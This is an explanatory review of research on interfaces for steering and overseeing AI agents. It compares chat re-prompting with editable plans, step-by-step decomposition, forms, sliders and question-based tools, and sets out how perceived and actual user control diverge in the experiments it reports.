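# Interfaces for directing AI agents: the control users feel and the control they have

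## Re-prompting, agents and the two kinds of control

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several actions, such as running code, using websites or editing files. Someone who gives an agent work needs a way to state the task, follow what the agent does and correct it. The interface may be a plain chat window, or it may present the work as steps, a plan, a series of approval requests or a result that the user can edit. The interface can change both how much control users feel they have and how much their interventions alter the result, but a change that increases one does not always increase the other.

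### From a request to a result

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and stops, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the task is done or the agent needs the user's input. In its example, a user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and files it in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again. Besides the AI model, an agent has a set of instructions and limits (the "harness"), tools such as email or a calendar, and an environment that determines which files and systems it can reach.

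The same thing happens with smaller tasks. A user types, "Move Thursday's planning meeting to next week and tell the team." The agent reads the calendars, picks Tuesday at nine, changes the event, finds a mailing list called "team", writes a message and sends it. The request didn't specify which day would suit, whose availability mattered or who "the team" were, so the agent decided. *Symbiotic AI* (Bovo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a general shift from explicit commands to goals. A person who used to open the mail program, enter the address and press send now states only the outcome, and leaves the small decisions in those steps to the agent.

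### Re-prompting

Suppose an agent schedules a meeting for nine on Tuesday, which is the middle of the night for one colleague, and invites all forty people on the "team" list when only five attend. In a chat interface, the user discovers these mistakes in the finished work and has to re-prompt, which means sending another message to correct what the AI produced. The user must notice each mistake, guess which step caused it and describe a correction that the agent will act on as intended.

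Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, note that users of most commercial chat tools can steer the AI only after it has produced a whole solution. They watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and a plug-in that ran code. Of their 301 prompts, 106 steered the AI and 36 corrected an assumption it had made. Ordinary users also ask for changes after seeing an answer. In Pyae's (2026) survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, reported in *Verification Without Distrust*, 75% agreed that they often ask the chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve its answer.

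Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested how much such corrections achieve. They showed each participant an image that a text-to-image model had generated and gave them five attempts to make the same model reproduce it. The model had already made the image, so a failure could not mean that it was unable to. Over ten models and 554 goal images, other people judged the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no progress. Rewriting the first prompt without any knowledge of the goal gave more than half of the same improvement, so much of the gain came from having more tries. In 62% of cases, judges thought that the last prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it, so poor wording was not always to blame. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages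 do not measure how current ones perform.

The reasoning behind the test has aged better. Let B be the value to the user of the best possible output, M the value of the best output the model can produce, and U the value of the output the user ends up with. Then

B − U = (B − M) + (M − U)

Vafa and colleagues call the first bracket the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. A more capable model narrows the producibility gap, while an interface for directing an agent mainly affects the steerability gap. In the meeting errand, the agent can book Wednesday afternoon and write to five people, so the whole shortfall is in steerability.

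A correction can also spoil what was already right. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) scored rewritten texts on several attributes, including reading difficulty, and found that language models changed attributes the user had not asked them to change. A user who asks for a later time in an announcement may find its wording changed too. *Software as Content* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to chat as a medium because users have to describe the objects of the task, as on a command line, when they would do better to see them and act on them.

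### Where a user can step in

Re-prompting is one opening among several. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 publicly available agent systems and found, among other things, visible plans and actions, controls for pausing the agent or taking over from it, and user-written rules for when it must ask permission. For the meeting errand the openings are these:

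| Point | What the user can do | In the meeting errand |
|---|---|---|
| The request | State the goal, the limits and the preferences | Ask for an afternoon, and name the five people to tell |
| The plan | Read, edit or reject the steps the agent proposes | Spot "email the team list" and replace it with the attendees |
| Each action | Allow or deny it, pause the agent, or take over | Block the email and write it by hand |
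| The finished work | Check it, then accept, edit or re-prompt | Open the calendar and notice the nine o'clock start |
| The undo | Reverse an action, or repair its effects | Move the event back, and send forty people a correction |

Products already offer several of these. Anthropic lets users set a permission for each kind of action, so that an agent may read a calendar freely but must show an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny a single action, before it sends an invitation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also has a plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan for the user to review before it acts.

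The earlier the user steps in, the easier the repair, but the harder it is to know that one is needed. Naming the five attendees in the request takes a few words, but only a user who foresees the confusion over "team" will type them. Afterwards the mistake is obvious, but forty people have read the message. The user can move a calendar entry back but cannot unsend an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used an AI model to classify agents' actions and estimated that only 0.8% of those taken through Anthropic's programming interface were irreversible. It gave emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

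### Perceived control and actual control

The argument over how much to hand to software is older than language models. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and see the effect at once. He held that users who understand and control a system can take responsibility for what they do with it. Pattie Maes argued for software agents that learn users' habits and act on their behalf, because people had more to keep track of than they could manage. She saw agents as complementing direct manipulation, and agreed that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman also spoke of the feeling of control, though he wanted researchers to measure performance first and satisfaction second.

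Psychologists keep the feeling and the fact apart. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, sorted more than 100 terms and separated objective control from subjective control and from experiences of control. For AI agents, perceived control is how far users say they can influence what the agent does and what comes out. Actual control is how far users' interventions change the outcome in the direction they want. Researchers can measure the first by asking. The second takes a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, for which Msetfi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, use a standard formula:

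ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Here P is a probability and the bar means "given". In an invented example, a user edits the agent's plan in 100 errands, and 90 turn out right. In 100 similar errands the user leaves the plan alone, and 85 turn out right, so ΔP is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The user sees that 90% of the edited errands succeeded and may well credit the edits, although most of those errands would have gone right anyway.

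People do make this error. Msetfi and colleagues put an app on the phones of 106 students. At intervals through the day a button appeared, and afterwards a sound played with the same probability whether or not the student had pressed it, so ΔP was zero. On a scale from −100 to 100, students without signs of depression rated their control at about 15 on average, and mildly depressed students at about 1. Under one of the two sets of instructions, students also felt more control when the sound played often. If that carries over to agents, an agent that is usually right will make its users feel in control whether or not their interventions have any effect.

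Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, found mismatches between felt and actual control in both directions. They exposed 130 people to bursts of noise and unpleasant electric shocks, and told all of them that the correct key would end the episode. This was true for 50 people. For the other 80 the keys did nothing, yet 38 of them fell into the groups whose ratings of their own control were middling or rising. Eight of the 50 who had real control fell into the group with low ratings. These eight pressed the right key only about a quarter of the time, which suggests that most of them never worked out what the keys did. A control that users cannot work out gives them little actual control, even if it functions correctly. On average, though, people with working keys did rate their control higher,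 at 3.4 out of 7, against 2.7 and 2.2 in the two groups whose keys did nothing.

The meeting errand can go wrong in the same two ways. In one version, the interface shows five editable steps, each with an approval button. The user changes Tuesday to Wednesday, approves every step and feels in control. But the last step, "notify team", does not list the recipients, so the user's review doesn't prevent the mistake that matters, which is emailing forty people. In the other version, there is only a text box. The user adds a sentence naming an afternoon and five people, then sees nothing until the agent has finished. The user would probably report little control, even though that sentence determined the outcome. If the mail system also holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, the user could have stopped a bad email too, but may not know that.

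An approval button lets users decide whether to use an AI's output, but according to *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), this final choice does not by itself give them control over the action that follows. People also mean different things when they say they feel in control. In the two experiments in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), people who instructed a computer felt agency over its action but not over the final outcome. When asked to judge who had caused the outcome, they named themselves only if they had been able to control it. A questionnaire item such as "I felt in control" could measure a feeling of agency over the action, a feeling of agency over the outcome, or a judgement about who caused the outcome.

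Users can prefer an interface even when they feel less in control of it. Eleven of the 12 participants in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) preferred the version in which an AI built the editing controls, although they felt less control with it. They could adjust whatever the AI proposed but had less say in how it initially framed the task.

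### Steering, verification, oversight and trust

Steering means moving the agent from what it is doing towards what the user wants, for example by re-prompting it or editing its plan. Verification means checking whether the agent's work is correct and meets the request, including whether a result that seems fine rests on wrong assumptions. Oversight means noticing what an agent does wrong and being able to stop or correct it, so it requires both attention and a way to intervene. A user who follows the trace (the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that the interface shows) may notice that the agent has chosen the wrong mailing list but have no way to stop the email. Another user may have a stop button but be looking at a different window. Feng and colleagues warn that requiring someone to watch does not guarantee that they pay attention.

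Trust is an attitude, which Pyae, following earlier research on automation, defines as the belief that a system will help achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibrated trust means trusting the agent's work when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting work that is wrong. A user who reads "I've told the team" and closes the window has overrelied if the list was wrong, but if it was right, the same behaviour did no harm and saved a minute. To detect overreliance, an experimenter therefore has to include tasks on which the agent fails, rather than only count how often people accept its work.

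Pyae found no sign that more trusting users check less. The correlation between trust and double-checking was 0.01, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The survey measured each with a single question, and most respondents were students, so a weak link could still exist. Perceived control was also almost unrelated to checking (0.06), but it was modestly related to feeling comfortable telling the chatbot that it is wrong (0.30). Perhaps people feel in control when they intervene rather than when they inspect, though this kind of survey cannot show causation.

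### How the experiments compare interfaces

Most experiments compare a new interface with a baseline, a plainer interface that is usually a chat. In a within-subjects study, every participant uses every version. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had 18 people try a chat baseline and two interfaces that split a data analysis into editable parts. Participants felt more in control with the new interfaces, but task success and completion time stayed about the same. Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between fast and slow workers, so a small group can be enough. However, practice with one version carries over to the next, so researchers normally vary the order. Participants can also often tell which version is new, which is more likely to affect their ratings than their performance. A between-subjects study, such as the experiment with shocks and keys, gives each group only one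 condition. This avoids the carry-over but requires more people.

Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. An effect size measures how large the difference is. One common measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much individuals vary. Pyae's respondents rated their satisfaction at 4.22 out of 5 and their perceived control at 3.33, a gap of 0.88 before rounding. The gap had a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 1.2 points across respondents, and dividing 0.88 by 1.2 gives a d of roughly 0.7. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

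Small studies can easily miss real effects. A within-subjects comparison of two averages with 18 people has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the effect size (d) is about 0.7 or more. When such a study finds no difference in results, the new interface may still have helped or harmed by a smaller amount.

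## Breaking the task into steps the user can edit

Task decomposition splits a task into smaller parts that the user can see and, in some interfaces, edit. Editing lets the user correct the part that is wrong instead of re-prompting and reading another full answer.

### Linking small prompts

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) presented an early version of this idea. It linked several small prompts, so that the answer to one became the input to the next, and let users inspect and edit everything in between. In the paper's example, a user wants to turn blunt feedback on Alex's presentation into a friendly review with concrete suggestions. Given a single prompt, the language model wrote a bland paragraph that lacked suggestions for some of Alex's problems. In the chain, the first prompt extracts the problems, such as too much text on the slides. The second produces suggestions for each problem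 separately, and the third turns everything into a paragraph. Users can delete suggestions they dislike before the third prompt runs. They can also reword any prompt, or add, remove and reconnect steps.

In the experiment, 20 people did a task once with a chain and once with a plain text box for prompts. Both interfaces ran LaMDA, a Google language model. Participants rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. Two judges, who did not know which interface each text came from, preferred the chained version 85% and 80% of the time. Participants took 14.6 minutes on average with the chain and 12.4 with the text box, a difference that could easily be chance.

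The chain also changed how people worked. They reran the model without changing the prompt, hoping for a better answer, 51% of the time with the text box and 36% of the time with the chain. When they edited, they refined what the model had written 77% of the time with the chain, compared with 41% with the text box, and they threw its text away less often. One participant who tried to fit all the steps into a single long prompt in the text box became "very nervous to edit anything" because a change in one place might affect everything else.

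It is unclear whether the users' edits improved the texts. Wu and colleagues built the chains themselves and asked participants to keep to them at first. A model as limited as LaMDA may well write better when each prompt covers a smaller task, even if nobody edits the steps. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a chain that ran without editing. Nine participants found the chains more complex and harder to learn, and four had trouble seeing how changing one step would affect the final text. Three preferred the text box for trying things out.

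### Three interfaces for one data task

Kazemitabaar and colleagues applied decomposition to data analysis, where an AI writes and runs code to answer questions about a table. Of the 301 prompts in their preliminary study with ChatGPT, 76 explored the data, 57 helped check the AI's work and 21 asked for an explanation, in addition to the steering and corrections described earlier. Participants typed all of these into the same conversation as the task itself. The average conversation contained 20 messages from the AI, which averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation each. Participants lost track of the assumptions that had accumulated. Some wanted an undo button and, without one, typed requests such as "undo the last step".

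The researchers then built two interfaces that show the AI's assumptions and let users edit them, along with a chat interface for comparison. All three used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model several generations behind those of late 2026. In one task, the user has a table of data science salaries and wants the ten positions with the highest mean salary for remote work at companies based in the United States. The AI could go wrong in two places, because the country codes need cleaning and it has to use a column called "remote ratio" to work out which jobs are remote.

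In the chat, called Conversational, the AI lists its assumptions and actions as bullet points, then immediately writes and runs code for the whole task. The user gets a top ten, but can't edit the assumptions or the code. A user who suspects that some American companies are missing can read the code, open the intermediate tables and send a follow-up message.

Stepwise shows one step at a time. The AI might first propose keeping only the American companies, listing its assumptions about the country column, each paired with the action that follows from it. The user can edit, add, delete or reorder these pairs. When the user is satisfied, the AI writes and runs the code for this step, and the user can inspect the filtered table and change the code. The AI then proposes the next step, perhaps selecting the remote jobs.

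Phasewise covers the whole task in each of three phases. In the first, the AI lists the columns it considers relevant, its assumptions about each, and its assumptions about what the answer should look like. The user can open a table of a column's values and how often each occurs, which may help them spot odd country codes. The second phase is a plan in ordinary language, with some optional steps that the user can tick. In the third, the AI writes all the code at once. Phasewise stops less often than Stepwise and gives the user more to read each time, but it shows the whole plan before any code is written.

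Both interfaces also had features the chat lacked. Users could edit the code by hand, select a line and ask the AI to explain or rewrite it, and use a side panel to ask questions about the data ("side queries") without disturbing the main task.

### Results of the experiment

Kazemitabaar and colleagues recruited 18 people who could program in Python and regularly analysed data. Each did two tasks with each interface, in varying order, for a total of 108 task episodes, 36 per interface. The researchers had chosen the tasks, and altered some of the data, so that the AI would go wrong. They ran each task ten times on all three systems without help from a user, and the AI failed every time.

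Each task contained two problems, and participants had 15 minutes to get both fixed. They knew that finding the AI's mistakes was their responsibility. When a participant said a task was finished, the experimenter checked the answer and, if an error remained, gave a hint about it, up to two hints per task.

| | Conversational | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task episodes | 36 | 36 | 36 |
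| Not completed | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed after a participant missed an error | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Mean time for completed tasks | 543 seconds | 588 seconds | 658 seconds |

The differences in hints and in time were not statistically significant. Only seven tasks were left uncompleted, too few to test, and one participant accounted for three of them.

In the questionnaires, however, participants reported feeling significantly more in control of the AI's analysis process with Stepwise (p = .001, where p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large) and with Phasewise (p = .004) than with the chat. The effect size was .42 in both cases, between small and medium, so the low p-values suggest that the shift was fairly consistent but not dramatic.

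Participants also found it easier to step in and correct the AI when it went wrong, with effect sizes of 1.05 for Stepwise and .55 for Phasewise. They found verification easier too (1.44 and .47), although these differences only just met the stricter threshold the researchers used for multiple comparisons. Participants using Stepwise still needed eight hints.

The interfaces did not differ significantly in how easy participants found it to steer the AI towards the solution they wanted, or in how successful they felt. Participants did feel more in control, but that question was about the AI's process, while the steering question was about reaching a solution. They may have felt that they had more say in how the AI worked while finding it just as hard to get the right answer. This would fit the earlier finding that people who instruct a computer can feel agency over its action without feeling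 it over the outcome.

### Why editing felt like control

Part of the explanation is that being able to edit an assumption encourages users to question it. One participant said that when the chat presented fixed assumptions, they would "just go with it". Five participants connected the fixed assumptions with frustration or a lack of control. The size of the steps also mattered. Another participant was not afraid to change what the AI was doing in Stepwise, because each step contained only a couple of lines.

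Small corrections were also awkward to make by message. One person copied a line of the AI's code into the chat, edited it there and asked the AI to put it back. With the new interfaces, participants could change a threshold themselves, and most appreciated this. Ten people selected a line and asked the AI to rewrite it. In the salary task, one of them selected the line that kept only rows where the company's location was exactly "US", and asked for any entry containing "US". The request could be short because the selection showed the AI where to make the change.

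Participants used the side queries most, 82 times in total. About three quarters of these were attempts to understand the data. One person plotted the values in a column to choose a better cut-off for extreme values. Others used what they learned to correct an assumption or add a step to the plan. In the chat, the same questions interrupted the main conversation.

In some cases the extra information clearly helped someone find an error. One task asked for the most popular Korean dramas with only one genre. Some dramas had the genre "Unknown", and the AI treated this as a real genre. A participant using Phasewise noticed "Unknown" in the table of values and immediately changed the assumption. Seven participants said they valued this summary of each column.

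These accounts make it hard to attribute the gap in felt control to decomposition alone. Participants missed having editable code and a side panel in the chat, and adding them might have closed some of the gap. Decomposition also did not remove the need for expertise. With all three interfaces, participants checked the work mainly by reading code and looking at intermediate tables, and some got stuck on functions they did not know.

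Checking small steps can also make a final check seem unnecessary. After inspecting each step in Stepwise, one participant felt less need to validate the result. This is reasonable only if the steps show every assumption that matters, and the "notify team" step in the meeting errand did not.

### Why some participants preferred chat

Five of the 18 participants sometimes preferred to steer by writing messages. One found messages more predictable, saying "I know exactly how writing a prompt is going to affect it", whereas they could not tell how changing an assumption in Phasewise would alter the outcome. Another found ordinary language easier and faster than Stepwise, which felt like trying to "change the syntax of the AI". A third worried about phrasing things properly when entering structured input, but in the chat could leave the AI to work out what they meant. This participant had also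 said that editable assumptions made them more critical of the AI, so the extra scrutiny took effort they did not always want to make.

Many participants wanted to see a result before they corrected anything. With the new interfaces, they first had to get through assumptions or plans, which often lacked the detail needed to make a decision. One participant wanted to see the code even when the plan looked reasonable, because they expected the code to contain errors. Another said the chat was easier with their small working memory, because every message produced a complete result to check.

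Phasewise and Stepwise also had opposite weaknesses. Participants felt significantly more overwhelmed by the amount of information in Phasewise than in the chat, and some of the assumptions it displayed were irrelevant to their task. Four people criticised Stepwise for not showing what would come next. They had to approve a step without knowing what it would lead to, and could discover later that they had committed too early.

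Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI attempts the whole task first, then gives the user many points at which to inspect and change it. Users would get a result quickly and could focus on the parts that look wrong. This carries little risk when the task is analysing a table, since a bad first attempt leaves the data unchanged. It would work poorly for the meeting errand from earlier, where the first attempt sends an email to forty people.

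### Edits that users avoided

Participants were not always willing to use the edit button. In Stepwise and Phasewise, the AI generated each part from the parts above it. When a user changed something near the top, the AI regenerated everything below, and the new version lost any changes the user had already made there. For example, a user might correct the code that selects remote jobs, then notice a wrong assumption about country codes in an earlier step. Correcting the assumption would discard the repair to the code. The interface kept the old version in a separate tab but did not carry the user's edits to the later steps over to the new version.

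One participant discovered this only after losing an edit. Others expected it and left earlier parts alone, or worried that they would have to reread everything after each small change. One participant suggested that the interface should only highlight the parts that a change would invalidate and let the user decide what to do about them.

Editing the code did not update the assumption above it either, so the screen could show one rule while the program followed another. Some participants avoided edits that would cause this mismatch. One accepted it, having by then "taken over from the AI".

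A less visible problem was that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes appeared to ignore an edited assumption when it wrote the code. The researchers suspected that the model could miss a small change among the many instructions in a complex prompt. They also warned that displaying assumptions separately could mislead users about how the model uses them. A user might edit an assumption, see the new wording and feel in control even though the code had not changed.

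*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a tool that ties the user's edits more closely to the result. STEPS turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and then uses fixed rules to describe each clause in a sentence. If the user replaces one column name with another in the sentence, the tool makes the same replacement in the query without using an AI model. For more complicated edits, an AI model rewrites only the affected clause, and further rules fit the clauses back together, so most of the query stays the same.

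In an experiment comparing STEPS with two other tools, 24 people had ten minutes with each to work on eight database tasks. Ten of them had never used SQL. With STEPS they solved 5.7 tasks correctly on average, and 86% of the queries they completed were right. They solved 3.5 tasks with 68% accuracy using a tool with drop-down menus, and 1.7 with 57% accuracy using a tool that asked yes-or-no questions. The differences were significant, and participants also felt most confident and successful with STEPS.

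However, the comparison tools were more restrictive than a chat. Eleven participants complained that the drop-down menus limited the changes they could make. Someone who knew what was wrong might have had no way to correct it, whereas a chat accepts any correction the user can put into words. Editable steps should improve results more when the alternative prevents corrections that users need. Queries are also short and built from a small set of clauses, so it is practical to link each sentence to a piece of code. Kazemitabaar and colleagues doubted that such an approach would extend easily to long analysis scripts.

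### What the similar results can show

The data analysis experiment was small, and its design could also hide a difference in results. Participants completed 35 of 36 tasks with the chat, so a better interface could hardly have raised the completion rate. The hints raised completion because anyone who stopped with a wrong answer learned that an error remained and got help finding it. In ordinary work, without those hints, the wrong list of salaries might have gone into a report.

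The number of hints is therefore more informative than the number of completed tasks. It fell from 13 with the chat to 8 with Stepwise, which would be a useful improvement, but with so few cases it could be chance. The number of uncompleted tasks, however, rose from 1 to 4.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often participants got the right answer without a hint. If each hint was given in a different task episode, they did so in 22 or 23 of 36 episodes with the chat, 24 to 26 with Phasewise and 24 to 28 with Stepwise. These are ranges because some people may have received a hint and still run out of time. Since the AI never succeeded alone in the trial runs, these shares are also crude estimates of ΔP, the measure of actual control introduced earlier, which is about 0.6 with the chat and 0.7 with the other two. Users had considerable control over the outcome with all three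 interfaces, and the data are compatible with either a modest advantage for the structured ones or no advantage.

This estimate covers everything participants did, including edits to the code, and doesn't measure how reliably a change to an assumption had its intended effect. Kazemitabaar and colleagues wrote that the interviews showed that participants felt more in control, and that future work should measure actual control. To measure it for a particular feature, researchers would have to record what users wanted each edit to change and compare that with what changed.

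The completion times are only a rough guide. Participants had to think aloud as they worked, which interferes with timing, and the times varied a great deal within each interface. Participants also had only about half an hour with each interface, not counting the tutorial, so the experiment could not show whether the structured interfaces become faster with practice.

Because the AI always failed without help, every pause gave the user a chance to prevent a real error. An AI that is usually right would make many of those pauses unnecessary, and the experiment did not measure how much the unnecessary pauses would burden users. The researchers also supplied the opening request for each task, so everyone faced the same errors, but this left out mistakes caused by badly stated requests.

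Later studies have also found better ratings without clearly better results. For example, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) found this when comparing spreadsheet agents with and without a plan mode. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested data science tasks that participants could more easily fail. They had 30 minutes to get an agent to build a working prediction model, such as one that forecast which customers would cancel a subscription. They received no hints about remaining errors, and the researchers judged the finished work. One group saw the agent's raw logs, and a second saw summaries of its steps with warnings about suspicious ones. The third used the MUSE interface, which also had summaries and warnings but let users ask about a step, check it or have it revised on the spot.

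Participants succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the raw logs and in 9 of 10 with each of the other two interfaces. Those who could revise a step on the spot resolved more warnings, 2.8 on average against 0.8, but did not succeed more often. This suggests that a readable account of the steps that marks the doubtful ones may improve success more than the ability to edit them in place. With only five people in each group, the difference between 5 and 9 successes could be chance. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, much newer models than GPT-4 Turbo, yet 56% of the warnings were about the agent making unchecked assumptions about the structure of the data, a problem also seen in the earlier study.

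## Using questions, forms and sliders instead of follow-up prompts

An AI often makes unchecked assumptions because the user's request left out details. An interface can let the user supply them by answering questions, filling in fields or moving sliders for qualities such as formality. The AI still produces the whole result in one go. These controls concern what the user wants, whereas editable assumptions, like those in Stepwise and Phasewise, concern how the AI will do the work.

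### How people prompt by default

Many people ask for everything at once when given a plain chat window. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, an AI model rated each conversation, and the researchers saw only grouped results. In 41% of conversations, users asked for the entire output at once, which was the lowest level of decomposition. The requests also tended to state vague, high-level goals.

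Higher stakes changed the length of conversations far more than their structure. Conversations about private, easily reversed tasks averaged 6.5 turns, while those about high-stakes tasks, such as contracts or regulatory filings, averaged 12.4, or 1.91 times as many. The decomposition score, which measures how much people broke up the work, was only 1.20 times as high, and the score for precise wording was 1.21 times as high. High-stakes tasks may be more complicated, which would lengthen conversations whatever the stakes. The data exclude Anthropic's agent products, and people may direct agents differently.

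About half of the conversations (49.7%) hit an obstacle. In 42% of these, a vague request and a misreading by the AI made each other worse. When users then corrected the misunderstanding or supplied missing information, the rating model judged the outcome productive 61.8% of the time. Rewording a request without changing its substance was less successful. A follow-up prompt seems to help most when it gives the AI new information, which forms and questions are meant to collect earlier.

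Some users cannot yet say what they want because they have not decided. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often turn to an AI before they have formed a clear goal, while methods that train models to ask clarifying questions usually assume a fixed one. A useful control may therefore have to show people options they had not considered, as well as record choices they have already made.

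### Sliders made for one draft

A writer may feel that a draft is wrong without being able to name the problem. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that gives such a writer sliders to try. The tool has a language model write 30 answers to the same prompt, then finds up to three directions along which the answers differ most in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. A second model names each slider by comparing answers from the two ends of its direction. For an urgent message to colleagues, the sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness".

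Moving a slider changes the activations while the model writes a new version:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

Here h is the activation at the current point in the text and ‖h‖ is its size. Each v is one of the directions, scaled to length 1, and each α is a slider's position, from −1.5 to 1.5. With every slider at 0, h′ equals h and the model writes as usual. With one slider at 0.5, the tool adds a vector half as large as the activation. The writer can view the differences between versions and add a slider by typing in a quality that the existing ones do not cover.

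In the experiment, 16 people revised drafts with the sliders and with a chat that ran the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They spent 3.2 minutes per task with the sliders and 5.7 with the chat. The median rating for mental demand was 2 out of 7 with the sliders and 5 with the chat. Participants made slightly more changes with the sliders, so each change took less time.

Although the sliders took less effort, participants were divided on which interface gave them more control over the text. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with the chat. Eight would use the sliders for their own writing and eight would use the chat. The median success rating was 6 out of 7 for both. Nobody rated the finished texts without knowing which interface had produced them, so the experiment cannot show whether the faster revisions were as good. Participants decided when to stop, and may have accepted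 a text sooner with the sliders because there were only a few to adjust.

The even split may also understate what the tool offers. DimSteer accepts typed instructions, but the researchers asked participants to rely on the sliders so they could test them separately. Participants had no suitable slider for changing a fact or reordering paragraphs. One who preferred the chat valued the "freedom to explain what exactly I want", and several wanted both sliders and chat.

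The sliders were better at helping people discover what they wanted. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wished to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One of them wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but had no word for this, and liked the slider called "Dissonance". But the sliders were less exact than their labels suggest. Participants gave a median rating of 4.5, where 4 is neutral, to the statement that each slider changed only what its label described. Thirteen used the view of differences to see what else had changed.

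DimSteer needs access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outside developers. An ordinary chat model may be able to suggest suitable controls instead. In a blind comparison of labels alone, eight people found 84% of a chat model's suggestions useful and 81% of DimSteer's, but DimSteer's more often included something they had not anticipated.

### Panels for the goal and the structure

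The interface in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) requires much more thought from users before the first draft. It uses their opening request to generate a panel about the goal, with fields for the message, the reader, what the reader should do afterwards, the main objective and the depth. A second panel offers approaches to the analysis, ways to structure the document and points to address. The AI then writes a draft based on the user's choices. Someone proposing a four-day week for city employees would have to decide who the proposal must persuade, and of what, before seeing a draft.

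The experiment had 297 participants, each of whom wrote two professional briefs. For the first brief, 153 had the panels, and the other 144 had only a chat and an editable document. Both groups used GPT-5.3. An AI judge scored the briefs on seven aspects, including the argument and the evidence, on a scale from 1 to 4. Briefs written with the panels scored 0.09 points higher on average, an effect size of about 0.3. But participants with the panels rated their control 0.25 points lower on a five-point scale and found the AI less helpful. They took 28 minutes on average, compared with 16 for the other group.

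The size of the improvement in the briefs is uncertain. Human raters who scored a sample put the advantage at 0.44 points, but they saw the original layout, and the briefs written with the panels had more headings, which may have affected the scores. The AI judge scored plain text, and its scores agreed only moderately with the human raters'. Both found an advantage, and it remained after adjusting for the extra time. The scores measure how well a brief met the researchers' criteria, which is not quite the same as how close it came to what its writer wanted.

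Nobody had the panels for the second brief. People who had used them earlier still wrote slightly better briefs, by 0.07 points, in about the same time as the others. They also stated their goals more clearly in their prompts and divided the work up more. Some of the benefit therefore came from what people had learned to specify. However, 37% of the people who had used the panels still pasted in the wording of the assignment, compared with 44% of the other group.

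Participants' comments suggest why they felt less in control while doing better work. Some disliked having to specify everything at the start with little time. Others found it hard to choose between options such as being persuasive and appealing to emotion, a choice that takes some expertise. People also wanted more control after the draft appeared, for example by locking sentences they were happy with or refining their earlier choices. Kewenig and colleagues did not analyse these comments systematically. They also tested both panels together, so it is unclear which one improved the briefs or which one people disliked.

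### Answering questions about an email

Answering questions can reduce felt control even when it takes less effort than writing a prompt. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces ResQ, a tool that reads an incoming email and turns each point that needs a reply into a multiple-choice question. If a manager asks an employee to join the company's equipment committee, ResQ might ask whether the employee will accept the role and whether the annual inventory check is a problem. The user picks the answers, and GPT-4o drafts a polite reply for the user to edit.

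ResQ asks users questions to help them answer emails with AI. Twelve people in Japan answered six emails with ResQ, six by prompting the same kind of AI and six without AI. They felt significantly less control over the content with ResQ than with prompting, and less sense that they had written the reply, although they were just as free to type instructions and could ignore the questions or add their own answers.

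They also worked faster and reported less workload. The study measured speed as the number of characters in the final reply divided by the time taken, so a wordier draft would also have raised it. Eighteen other people rated the replies for politeness, readability and how well they met the sender's requests. On a seven-point scale, the three ratings average 5.7 for ResQ, 5.7 for prompting and 4.9 for unaided writing. ResQ's advantage was significant only over unaided writing, though a study this small could have missed a modest difference between ResQ and prompting.

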